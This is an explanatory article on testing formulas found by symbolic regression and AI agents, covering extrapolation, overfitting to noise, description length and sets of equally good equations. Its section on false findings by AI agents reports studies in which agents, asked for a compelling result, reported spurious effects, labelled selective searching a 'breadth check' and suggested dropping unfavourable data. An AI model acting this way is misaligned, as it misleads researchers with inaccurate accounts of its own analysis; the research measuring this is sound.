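Most of these checks compare a formula with what people already believe, so they can reject a true formula or pass a false one.

| Drip rate x | 3x/(8 − x) | x²/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 7.9 | 237 | 12.5 |
| 9 | −27 | 16.2 |

Between 0 and 5 the two formulas never differ by more than 0.25. The new formula, x²/5, is zero at zero, always rises and has no pole, so an auditor who distrusts poles would prefer it. If the enzyme theory is right, that choice would be dangerous, because a patient on a rate of 9 would accumulate the drug without limit while the formula predicted a level of 16.2. An auditor who knew that the level should rise in proportion to the dose at low doses would catch the error, because x²/5 is almost flat near zero.

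Checking an equation against prior beliefs can lead an auditor to reject a true result. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that determines how likely gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force, are to scatter in a certain way. Physicists had often presumed that it was zero. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the zero for more than three gluons, but mentions the exception that Guevara and colleagues explored. The usual argument requires a choice of reference direction that becomes impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. For part of that special case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a simple formula and another OpenAI model proved it. An auditor who took "this quantity is zero" as a known fact, without its conditions, would have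 rejected the formula.

Guevara and colleagues confirmed by calculation that the formula has the required symmetries and the correct limit when one gluon's energy goes to zero, none of which was evident from looking at it. Passing such checks is strong evidence for a formula that could easily have failed them, but weaker evidence if the search already used them to select its output. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), for instance, prompts a language model to rewrite each equation that violates a known constraint, giving it the reason for the failure and a suggested fix. The resulting equations should be more sensible, but the fact that they satisfy those constraints adds little reason to believe them.

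An auditor can also make a more demanding check: whether the formula follows from established theory. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that constraints on a formula's shape make it plausible but don't prove it. They describe AI-Descartes, a system that uses a theorem prover to measure how far a formula's predictions lie from those of a law derivable from stated axioms. This can eliminate formulas that fit the data by accident. But it needs a fairly complete set of axioms, which biology and medicine rarely have, and a real discovery may contradict the axioms. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) therefore treats a compact formula as a hypothesis to test against independent observations as well as symmetries, units and known limits.

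When a formula is meant to explain another model, the auditor also has to check that it describes that model correctly. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that after-the-fact explanations can give a false sense of understanding, and that researchers must validate them like anything else. An auditor could change an input that the formula treats as important and see whether the network's output changes as the formula predicts. The gravity formula with the nested sines needs this test too, because its faults could come from the network or from PySR's attempt to summarise it. A sensible formula would need the test even more, because an auditor might approve the formula while the hospital or laboratory kept using the network.

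## Do explicit equations predict better outside their data?

A formula can pass every check an auditor makes and still predict badly in new conditions. Suppose a cup of coffee cools from 90°C in a room at 20°C, and someone measures its temperature for the first half hour. Newton's law of cooling gives the temperature T after t minutes:

T = 20 + 70·exp(−t/20)

A quadratic through the temperatures at 0, 15 and 30 minutes stays within about one degree of this curve for the whole half hour. After an hour, the law gives 23.5°C, but the quadratic predicts that the coffee will warm back up to 59°C.

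The law does better because it follows from a rule about how the coffee cools, which is that it loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room. That rule still holds in the second half hour, so constants fitted in the first half hour still work. The quadratic's constants only describe the shape of the curve over the times measured. Many neural networks build their curves from straight pieces. If such a network fitted the first half hour perfectly, it would continue along its last piece and predict about 12°C after an hour, which is colder than the room. But the law also fails if someone opens a window and changes the room's temperature, because the 20 in the law stands for that temperature.

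In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) illustrate extrapolation with the same law, fitting a polynomial and a PySR formula to the first 35 minutes of cooling. The polynomial's later predictions fell below room temperature, while those of PySR's formula stayed much closer to the true temperatures. But the polynomial is also a formula, like the cubic for the falling stone, so this single example does not show whether formulas extrapolate better than opaque models.

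### Inside the range and outside it

Researchers usually test a model on randomly chosen points that they left out of the fitting but that come from the same range. This catches a model that has memorised its data, but it would barely distinguish between the two coffee curves.

The strongest result in favour of formulas comes from a test inside the range of the training data. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated datasets of 25 to 400 points from known formulas with two inputs and added varying amounts of random noise. For each dataset, they searched for the formula with the shortest description length and trained a neural network. No model can predict noisy measurements with a typical error smaller than the noise. The selected formulas reached that limit except when data were scarce or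 the noise was near the level at which the true formula stops being recoverable. The networks reached it only when the noise was high. As the noise fell, their error levelled off because they could not interpolate accurately enough between the data points.

However, every input in both the training and test data lay between −2 and 2. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen formula predicts better than a network between known data points when a simple formula produced the data, but it is not evidence about inputs outside that range, such as 5. The two formulas in the main experiment also came from the distribution that the search used to judge which formulas were plausible, which gave the search an advantage it might not have with data from nature.

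Testing equations outside the range of the data is difficult because some directions are more informative than others. Kahlmeyer and colleagues compare x² with x² + log x. At x = 100 the two differ by less than 0.05%, so slightly noisy data could not tell them apart, and the relative difference shrinks further at larger values. At x = 0.01, x² is almost zero, while x² + log x is about −4.6.

They therefore score programs on whether they recover the exact formula behind the data, reasoning that a program that finds the law will be right everywhere. In their main test of 1,000 secret formulas, PySR recovered 29% and an older program, gplearn, recovered 5%. Three others recovered none, including one based on the same kind of neural network as language models. Complexity was the main obstacle. On a public set of physics formulas, PySR recovered nearly all those with up to three operators and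 almost none with more than 13.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues present recovery of the true formula as a substitute for testing outside the training range, but their measure of recovery is close to such a test. They compare the returned formula with the true one at 1,000 random points, with every input between −100 and 100 regardless of the training range, and count a match only if the two have a constant difference or a constant ratio. In about seven cases out of ten, the best program returned a formula that failed to match somewhere in that wide region. Many of those formulas may still have been accurate slightly beyond the data, since the score doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. All the programs ran on their default settings, and a longer search might have recovered more formulas.

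Some formulas are made only for extrapolation, such as the "scaling laws" that AI developers use to predict from small training runs how well a much larger and more expensive model will perform. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an AI agent whose formulas extrapolated more accurately than the established human ones on every task. This is direct evidence that automated search can find formulas that stay accurate outside their data. But the comparison was again between formulas, so it doesn't show whether formulas extrapolate better than other kinds of models.

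### Predicting and explaining in invented worlds

Language models complicate these tests because they may have memorized the answer. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) contains 239 problems designed to prevent this. As *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, some of the problems are known laws solved for a different variable to make the formula look unfamiliar. The others combine known scientific terms with invented ones. The best system scored 31% when the benchmark appeared, though models have improved a great deal since.

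*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) lets agents choose their own experiments. Its 324 tasks alter known laws from 12 areas of physics and often embed the altered law in a larger system. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and that a very small amount of measurement noise halved their performance.

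A later study that uses the benchmark, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), describes two scores. For the first, a language model judges whether the submitted law has the right form, ignoring the values of its constants. For the second, a program compares the law's predictions with the true values at 5,000 inputs. A law with the right form but the wrong constants can do well on the first and badly on the second. The prediction score also leaves out outliers, which may make some formulas look better than they are. For example, a formula with a pole in the wrong place would produce a few enormous errors, the ones a user would most want to know about. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores forecasts of experiments under conditions held back from the agent and does not judge form.

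DiscoverPhysics shows most clearly how success at prediction can differ from success at explanation. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles, a force that reverses over time, or a steady drift in one direction. An agent has up to 16 rounds to release particles and observe their motion. It then submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The researchers fit any free constants in the program to the agent's data, then test the program on new particles. Another language model compares the explanation with a rubric written by experts.

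Wiemann and colleagues ran each of 11 models five times in every world. The table shows six of the models. Always guessing the particles' average position would give an error of about 1. A model passes a world if its error is below 0.1 and its explanation scores at least 0.9.

| Model | Explanation score (0 to 1) | Prediction error | Worlds passed on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26% |
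| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0% |

The explanation and prediction scores agree only loosely. The correlation between the two rankings of all 11 models is about 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of that agreement comes from the top and bottom of the rankings, where the same three models lead on both scores and the same one comes last. Among the other seven, models with higher explanation scores were if anything slightly worse at prediction. GPT-5.4's explanation score was twice that of gpt-oss-20b, but its prediction error was almost ten times as large.

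Of the two leading models, GPT-5.5 met the prediction threshold more often on the 11 public worlds, in 64% of its runs compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had the higher pass rate across all 22 worlds when a pass also required a good explanation. With more rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then refine its constants.

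One failed run shows how an explicit formula can fail outside its data. In a world where the force changes direction in a cycle of four time units, Opus took measurements at short times, concluded that the force was constant in time, and then chose even shorter times for its next experiments. The force still has 95% of its initial strength after 0.2 units, so the data seemed to confirm the formula. After two units, the force is as strong as it was at the start but acts in the opposite direction to the one the formula predicts. In another run in the same world, Opus measured for longer and found the cycle.

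A formula can predict well outside its data even if the explanation given for it is poor. In a world with "fractional" gravity, where an unusual field equation produces the force, Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the judge gave its explanation half marks for missing the unusual equation. In two dimensions, one version of that equation produces exactly an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159, and Qwen3.5 had estimated 0.16. It may have found the right formula without recognising the equation behind it, in which case the formula would extrapolate well.

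The benchmark's prediction scores mix tests inside and outside the range each agent explored, because it does not deliberately place its test particles outside that range. Every agent also had to submit a law, so the results cannot show whether an opaque model trained on the same trajectories would have predicted better or worse.

### The cloud-cover equation

Grundner and colleagues made that comparison by testing equations against polynomials and neural networks. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes about 80 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so they need a rule that estimates how much of each box is cloudy. The researchers derived such rules from a much finer simulation, with boxes about 2.5 kilometres wide, that covered 40 days in the summer of 2016 and 40 in the winter of 2020. They fitted all three kinds of model to most of the data and compared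 them on two held-out blocks of about ten days.

On those days the networks predicted more accurately than the equations. The best equation, which had 11 adjustable constants, had a mean squared error of 104, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points of cloud cover. The best network, which had 24 inputs, had a mean squared error of 31, or about 5.5 points. A network with four inputs was also more accurate than the equation, which has five, so the advantage did not come only from using more information.

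Grundner and colleagues then tested the methods on boxes of 40 and 20 kilometres without refitting them. Every method improved, probably because conditions in a smaller box are a better guide to its clouds. At 20 kilometres, the equation and a network with six inputs did best. The network with 24 inputs did worse relative to the others, though this may be because the researchers had averaged the training data vertically but not the new data.

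The hardest test used ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather also used for the monsoon equation. Its clouds contain up to twice as much ice as those in the fine simulation and usually less liquid water, so the inputs lay partly outside the range of the models' training data. The researchers tested each model before and after refitting it to ERA5 samples of different sizes. The table gives the mean squared errors.

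| ERA5 data used for refitting | Best equation | Networks with five or six inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Worse than the networks | About 300 |
| One column of air at one moment | 148 | 200 |
| 100 columns at all 1,368 moments | 62 | 25 to 29 |

Without refitting, every method failed, explaining less than 15% of the variance, and the equation did no better than the networks. After refitting on a single column of air, the equation did better than the networks. It has only 11 constants to refit, so a few measurements can improve it a lot. With about a year of data, the small networks were again more accurate than the equation, and with the full sample the methods ranked in the same order as on the original simulation.

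The constants changed considerably in the process. The constant that controls how cloud cover responds to changes in humidity with height fell by half. Because it is cubed, that part of the formula shrank by almost 90%. So the form of the equation carried over to the new data better than its constants did.

Not every equation had this advantage. A slightly simpler formula from PySR had an error of 217 after one column, worse than the small networks. A third equation, from a different search program, gave results that varied greatly depending on which column the researchers picked. They singled out the best of the three partly because of its performance on ERA5, so its lead may be slightly overstated.

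In their later study, Grundner and colleagues put the equation into the climate model ICON-A. With its original constants, the model's balance of incoming and outgoing radiation was far from what satellites observe. They therefore adjusted 24 constants automatically, ten of them in the equation, until short simulations matched observations. They tuned a version with the old cloud rule in the same way, then compared 20 simulated years from each version with observations.

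The typical error in the map of average cloud cover was 9.9 percentage points with the new equation and 11.7 with the old rule. The improvement was much larger over some oceans, and error fell by 76% over the Southern Ocean. Errors in temperature and rainfall hardly changed. Cloud cover was one of the tuning targets, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with something left out of the tuning, but both versions had the same targets.

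Grundner and colleagues also ran the model with the sea surface four degrees warmer. Cloud tops rose, low clouds thinned over much of the globe, and total cloud cover fell by 1.65%. These changes agree with physical expectations and with other climate models. Nobody has observed clouds in such a climate, so the run can show that the equation behaves sensibly there but not that it is accurate. The researchers did not run a neural network under the same conditions, so the case does not establish that the equation would predict the clouds of a warmer world better than a network would. It does support the claims that the equation improves on an older formula in a working climate model and adapts quickly to new data.

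### Testing a particular formula

If a model is a formula, people can inspect how it behaves outside its data. The cloud equation, for instance, contains a term that multiplies the square of a temperature difference by a humidity difference. Grundner and colleagues point out that this term dominates at extremely high temperatures, so the equation predicts total cloud when relative humidity is above about 60% and clear sky when it is below. No real atmosphere will get that hot, but a reader can work out where the term starts to matter. A reader can also see which constants represent conditions that might change, such as the room temperature in the law of cooling. Being able to inspect a formula doesn't make its predictions accurate, and a network that has predicted well in the new conditions is a safer choice than a formula that hasn't been tested there.

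To find out whether a formula is accurate outside its data, researchers need to test it under the kind of conditions in which people plan to use it. Ferretti and colleagues tested their monsoon equation on the last three of 21 summers, which is a fair test of forecasts for similar summers. For use in a warmer climate, a better test would be to fit the equation on the cooler summers and predict the hottest ones. Researchers should run the same test on a neural network and the older rainfall index, and report errors from before and after any refitting, because the cloud study would have given opposite answers before and after.

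Even then, the evidence would cover conditions only up to the hottest summer on record. Beyond that, the forecaster could compare the equation with detailed simulations of a warmer atmosphere, or look for places where similar conditions already occur. The forecast for a warmer climate would then be only as reliable as the assumption that the simulation is right, or that rain forms the same way in both places.

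## How often does the search find a law that is not there?

People usually see a formula before anyone has tested it in new conditions, so all they have is its fit to the data used to find it. If a program tries enough formulas, one will fit well by luck, even when the data contain no law. This is search-induced overfitting, and its severity depends on the number of formulas tried, the amount of data and the rule for choosing among them.

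### A million formulas and fifty points of noise

Suppose someone records 50 values of y that are noise, unrelated to x. A program proposes a function, such as x² or sin x, then fits a multiplier and a constant to match the values as closely as possible. R² is the share of the variance in y that the fitted function accounts for.

Think of the 50 values as an arrow in a space of 50 dimensions. Subtracting their average removes one dimension and leaves 49. The shape, evaluated at the same points, gives a second arrow, and R² is the squared cosine of the angle between them. If the noise is normally distributed, its arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared cosines with 49 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the average R² is 1/49, or 0.02. The full distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 24. Except when r is small, the chance that R² exceeds r is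 close to

P(R² > r) ≈ (1 − r)²⁴ / (8.7·√r)

For r = 0.4 this probability is about one in 1.2 million, so a single formula would almost never fit noise that well. But if a program tries a million independent shapes, the chance that at least one fits that well is slightly better than even. The table gives the median R² of the best formula.

| Independent formulas tried | Best R² on 50 points | Best R² on 500 points |
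|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The formulas in a real search are not independent. For the falling stone, 4.90·t·t and t·(4.87·t + 0.10) trace almost the same curve, so if one fits some noise well, the other will too, and trying both is hardly more likely to produce a good fit by chance than trying one. If a million formulas fell into 10,000 families of nearly identical curves, the best R² would be roughly 0.28 instead of 0.40.

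Other features of a search make a chance fit more likely. A constant inside a formula, like the a in sin(a·x), lets one formula take many shapes. PySR also builds new formulas from the ones that already fit, so it moves towards any accidental pattern in the noise. The number of formulas a program has tried is therefore a poor guide to how well it could fit noise.

### A constant that became a law

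In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) tested symbolic regression on data where y does not depend on x. They set y to 31 for every x and added random noise, using 10, 100 or 1,000 points and a noise standard deviation of 0.05, 0.5, 5 or 50. PySR with its default settings chose a formula more complex than a constant in all twelve combinations. Their own program, the Bayesian machine scientist, chose a constant every time, though noise sometimes moved its estimate away from 31.

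One cause is the rule for choosing a formula from the Pareto front. People often look for the "elbow", the point where extra complexity has just brought a large gain in accuracy. To find it, PySR scores each formula by comparing it with the next simpler one on the list. A constant can never be the elbow because there is no simpler formula for it to improve on, while every longer formula on the front has a slightly lower error and so a positive score. This rule alone might have led PySR to a straight line with a tiny slope, but it chose much more complex formulas.

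Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say the rest of the problem arises because the search minimises squared error. A formula with many constants may fit well for one choice of their values and badly for all the others. Under probability theory, the bad fits count too, so each constant carries a penalty of about ½ ln N, where N is the number of data points. Leaving out this penalty amounts to assuming in advance that formulas with more constants are more likely to be true, by a factor of about 32 per extra constant with 1,000 data points.

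They also tried a straight line, y = −2.3 + 4.1x. PySR found it when the noise was low but overfitted badly when the noise was high, even with many data points. The Bayesian program sometimes chose too simple a formula at high noise, but the error this caused was small compared with the noise.

The developers of a rival program ran these tests, using default settings. The constant was on PySR's list, so a person who read the whole list could have picked it. With noise of 0.05, the wrong formula must stay very close to 31 at the measured points, so its predictions there would do no harm. But someone who read the formula as a theory would wrongly conclude that y depends on x.

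### Laws that the search misses

A search can also overlook a law that is there. Desmond gave six programs 100,000 noiseless points from an undisclosed function of one variable. One of the six, which Desmond helped to develop, tries every formula up to a chosen complexity. At complexity seven its error dropped sharply, and the formula responsible was

y = 0.3989 · 0.6065^(x²)

The constants are very nearly 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, so the formula is the standard bell curve. With the exact constants, the error was zero to within the computer's precision. Of the other five programs, only Operon found the bell curve, in a needlessly long version with complexity 11. PySR, DataModeler, FFX and QLattice returned approximations, and a reader could not tell from their lists that a short exact formula existed.

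The benchmark suits an exhaustive search because the function is short and the data are perfect. Searching every formula up to complexity ten takes about 200 hours of processor time, and the time grows exponentially with complexity, so searching exhaustively for longer laws is impractical. People still depend on programs that may miss those laws, with unknown probability.

No program can recover the true law from data that are too noisy. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo explain that above a certain level of noise, a trivial formula becomes more plausible given the data than the true one. A program that then returns a constant has missed the law, but its answer is the correct inference from the data.

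### Charging for every symbol and digit

Both of these groups choose formulas by description length. Desmond's version measures it in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits:

L = −log(likelihood) + k·log n + Σ log c + Σ (log|θ| + ½·log I − ½·log 3)

The likelihood is the probability of the data under the formula when its constants take their best-fitting values. Its negative logarithm is the length of the code needed to describe how the data deviate from the formula.

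The next term is the amount of information needed to specify the formula's structure. A formula with k nodes, built from n different symbols, is one of nᵏ possible sequences, so specifying it takes k·log n nats. Each whole number c that appears when the program simplifies the formula adds log c nats.

The last sum is the description length of the fitted constants θ. Each constant needs only enough precision that rounding it does little damage to the fit. The Fisher information, I, measures how quickly the fit worsens as the constant moves from its best value, and the best step size for rounding is √(12/I). Stating a constant means giving its sign and how many steps it is from zero. The sign adds log 2 to the description length and the number of steps adds log(|θ|/√(12/I)), which together give the expression in the sum.

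For the falling stone, if the measurements are accurate to about half a metre, the costs in nats are:

| Cost | 16.3·t | 4.90·t·t |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Constant | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Deviations | 984 | 3.6 |
| Total | 992 | 13.7 |

Without a penalty for precision, a formula can hide a whole dataset in one number. For example, joining the values 0.27, 0.31 and 0.84 gives the constant 0.273184. Its first two decimal digits give the first value. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.3184, whose first two decimal digits give the second value. Repeating that step leaves 0.84, the third value.

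Steven Piantadosi published a smooth formula that does this in 2018, and Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains how a version of it works:

y = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the index of each data point, τ is the number of bits of accuracy wanted for each point, and α is the only constant fitted to the data. Boué chose values of α that draw animals and reproduce a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". For 50 points at eight bits each, α needs 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. The formula stores the data without capturing any pattern in them, so its predictions beyond the last point are worthless.

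This formula has a complexity of 11 if we count nodes and 1 if we count fitted constants, however much data it holds. Description length penalizes it through I. Each step in x multiplies the effect of a change in α by 2⁸, so the last of the 50 points depends on α's last digits, and stating α takes about 277 nats, the same as sending the 50 values directly. An ordinary double-precision number holds 53 bits, enough to hide six such points, so this limit on precision gives little protection to a dataset as small as the stone's four measurements.

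A short description length still doesn't prove that a law is real. Desmond applied the exhaustive search to 32 measurements of how fast the universe has expanded at different times. The top-ranked formula was a two-symbol simplification of the standard equation, and the method scored it as about 1,240 times as probable as the standard equation. Thirty-seven other formulas also ranked above the standard equation. Desmond does not conclude that cosmologists are wrong. The formulas barely differ over the range of the measurements, and the method ranks the shorter of two formulas higher when the data can't distinguish between them.

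With even less data, the results become strange. Theories of the universe's first moments have to match, in effect, three measured numbers, and the search's top formula for them was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))). Desmond then replaced the penalty for structure with one that is lower for combinations of symbols common in published theories. The search returned more conventional formulas because the new penalty favours them.

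### Guarding against a lucky fit

The simplest protection is to keep some data out of the search and test the chosen formula on that data. A formula that reached an R² of 0.4 on noise will usually do no better than any other on fresh noise. This protection fails if someone tries a thousand formulas on the test data and reports the best, because the test has then become part of the search. Ferretti and colleagues guarded against this by validating on data from three other summers before the final test.

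Reusing held-out data does not always cause problems. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose terms for an equation, and uses the same held-out data both to discard weak terms and to steer the search. The paper reports no overfitting from this. But the search considers only about 150 equations by default, far fewer than a long PySR run, so a wrong equation is less likely to fit the held-out data by chance.

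Shuffling the data measures how well a search can do by luck. Researchers randomly reassign the y values to the x values, which destroys any relationship, then repeat the search and record the best formula's score. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) builds the distribution of R² under no relationship this way. In a formula search, shuffling also accounts for correlated candidates, because the shuffled searches contain the same near-duplicates as the real one. It would have shown that the formulas PySR fitted to a constant were spurious, since shuffled noise would have produced others just as good.

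A shuffle test has to repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset. *Ranking Prompt-Plateau Correlations in Gamma-Ray Bursts with Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a PySR search for what determines the brightness of the X-ray plateau that follows some cosmic explosions. The researchers tried 377 sets of up to three variables and chose a formula that uses the explosion's peak brightness and the plateau's duration. They then shuffled the data 100 times and got a p-value of about 0.01, roughly the lowest that 100 shuffles can give. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no relationship.) But on each shuffle they ran only a quick search over the five best sets of variables, which had fewer chances of finding a strong result by luck than the real search did.

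Luck is probably not the main worry in this case. The formula's R² was 0.82 on 246 explosions, whereas the best of a billion independent formulas fitted to 246 points of pure noise would typically reach only 0.14. A bigger concern is that both brightnesses are calculated from the same distance estimate, so they would rise and fall together even without a physical link. Shuffling can't detect this because it destroys that connection along with every other. When the researchers removed the dependence on distance, R² fell to 0.62.

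Repeating a search with different random seeds, which set its random choices, tests the search more than the formula. Cox and colleagues ran PySR five times on one of their simulated datasets, and R² on test data ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, so a single run might have produced a poor formula. Agreement between seeds is a good sign that the search is not missing something obvious. It is weaker evidence of a law, because every run fits data with the same noise. For example, an exhaustive search of pure noise would return the same false formula each time.

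Researchers can also count the formulas tried and require a better fit when the search is longer. The usual correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tries. After a million tries, an R² of 0.4 on 50 points has a corrected p-value of about 0.8, which is no evidence of a law, while an R² of 0.6 has one of about 0.00004 and would be hard to dismiss. The correction is stricter than necessary when formulas resemble one another. The k·log n term in the description length works similarly, but it counts every formula that could have been written at that length, including those the program never tried.

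### Equations a language model already knows

False discoveries are harder to count when a language model proposes the formulas, because it has read the results of other people's searches. Given columns labelled as planets' distances and periods, a model could write down Kepler's third law without using the data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that earlier tests of whether programs recover known formulas used a small number of published formulas. Benchmarks with disguised or altered laws make it harder for a model to recite the answer, but they do not measure how often models recite when scientists use them on real problems.

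A recited formula can be correct, and a model that goes straight to a plausible one has had little opportunity to overfit. But it is hard to know what the good fit adds. The data are a fair test of the formula if it came from other data, but if earlier scientists derived it from these same measurements, the fit counts old evidence twice. A model might also force a familiar law onto data that follow a different one.

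Researchers can test whether an agent is relying on names it recognises by changing the names and leaving the numbers alone. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) replaced column names with labels like "feature1", or swapped the names around, to see whether an agent's conclusion changed. The reverse test is to keep the names and shuffle the numbers. An agent that still reports Kepler's law after someone has scrambled the orbital periods is not using the data.

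### False findings by AI agents

Agents that analyse data on their own search in another way when they choose which variables to use, which cases to leave out and which result to report. Studies so far have measured this in tests of whether an effect exists rather than in searches for equations, but chance can produce false findings in the same way in both.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset covered 2,000 people, half of them in the programme, with nine outcomes measured twice. The researchers asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore. A valid test of one effect chosen in advance, using the usual threshold of a p-value of 0.05 or less, should give a false positive 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant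 effect in 54% of datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

If the 18 measurements were independent, testing them all and reporting the best would give a false finding only about 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna probably also varied the groups of people or the form of the analysis. Its code was sound: when Gunsilius and colleagues ran the same analyses on new datasets with no effect, only 4% to 6% came out significant. A reviewer who checked each analysis line by line would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in choosing which one to report.

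How often an agent finds a false effect depends a great deal on the request. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with different assigned personas reached different conclusions from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced a similar difference with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using personas for and against immigration, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. When asked for a compelling effect, however, GPT-6-Luna reported one in almost every dataset that contained none. Users do ask for favourable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes sessions in which people running real product tests wanted positive results, and the agent suggested dropping the days with unfavourable readings.

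Rewolinski and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex was more cautious when they asked it yes-or-no questions about 11 real datasets. They ran it 100 times each on every dataset and on a version with every column shuffled. A "yes" was not well supported for six of the 11 datasets, but for five of those the agent's average answer was already "no". For the sixth, it leaned towards "yes" without clearly distinguishing the real data from the shuffled version. Single runs could still mislead, and the agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether other runs would support its conclusion.

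Agents' accounts of their own searches are also unreliable. In one analysis of attitudes to welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest result, after describing its trials of the others in its log as a "breadth check". Gunsilius and colleagues tested whether the results influenced this choice by resetting the agent and rerunning it on random parts of the data. It chose the same outcome in 79 of 500 runs where that outcome looked at least as significant as before, and in 32 of 500 where it looked less significant. Correcting for this preference raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding remained statistically significant. Agents sometimes apply a correction themselves, but this fails because they decide which analyses to count after seeing the data.

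In the simulated trials, correcting the results by replaying the agent cut GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5%. The correction needed up to 640 runs for each analysis and made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test of employment fixed in advance.

Registering the analysis in advance therefore takes less work and is more sensitive when people know what they want to test. In a search for equations, they don't know the formula beforehand because the search is meant to find it. They can still register the variables, the permitted operators and the rule for choosing from the list of candidate formulas, then register the chosen formula before anyone opens the test data. If those data are 50 points of pure noise, the formula has about one chance in 1.2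 million of reaching an R² of 0.4, however many others the program tried first.

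## What is hidden when only one of many good equations is shown?

A formula that does well on fresh data is unlikely to be a lucky fit, but other formulas might have done just as well. The two drip formulas, 3x/(8 − x) and x²/5, would both have passed a test on new patients at the recorded rates. A report that printed only one could be entirely accurate, but its reader would not know that the prediction at a rate of 9 depended on which formula the report happened to print.

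Statisticians call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of one crime. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define it as

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is the class of models considered, such as all formulas with up to ten nodes. L(f) is the loss of model f, a measure of how badly it performs, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. The tolerance, ε, is how much worse than f* a model can be and still belong to the set.

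If the loss is the description length in nats, a formula that is ε nats longer than the best one is e^ε times less probable under the method's assumptions. A tolerance of 3 nats therefore admits formulas up to about 20 times less probable than the best, and a tolerance of 7 nats admits formulas up to about 1,100 times less probable. The data don't determine which tolerance to use.

### Thirty-eight rivals to a standard equation

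Cosmologists use the Friedmann equation to describe how fast the universe has expanded at different times. In its simplest form it is H² = a + b(1 + z)³, where H is the expansion rate and z is the redshift, the fraction by which expansion has stretched a source's light on its way to us. A larger z means an earlier time. The constant a stands for dark energy and b for matter, which thins out as the universe grows.

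*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) reports the full results of an exhaustive search of about 5.2 million formulas. On 32 "cosmic chronometer" measurements, which are based on the ages of stars in old galaxies, 38 formulas beat the standard Friedmann equation. The best of them was shorter than the Friedmann equation and led it by 7.12 nats, or odds of about 1,240 to 1. On a second dataset of 1,590 supernovae, whose brightness reveals their distance, 36 formulas beat the Friedmann equation. The best led by 4.91 nats, which Desmond converts to odds of about 136 to 1.

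The separate costs, in nats, show where the lead comes from.

| Data and formula for H² | Deviations | Structure | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronometers: a(1 + z)² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| Chronometers: Friedmann | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
| Supernovae: a(1 + z)^(1 + z) | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| Supernovae: Friedmann | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

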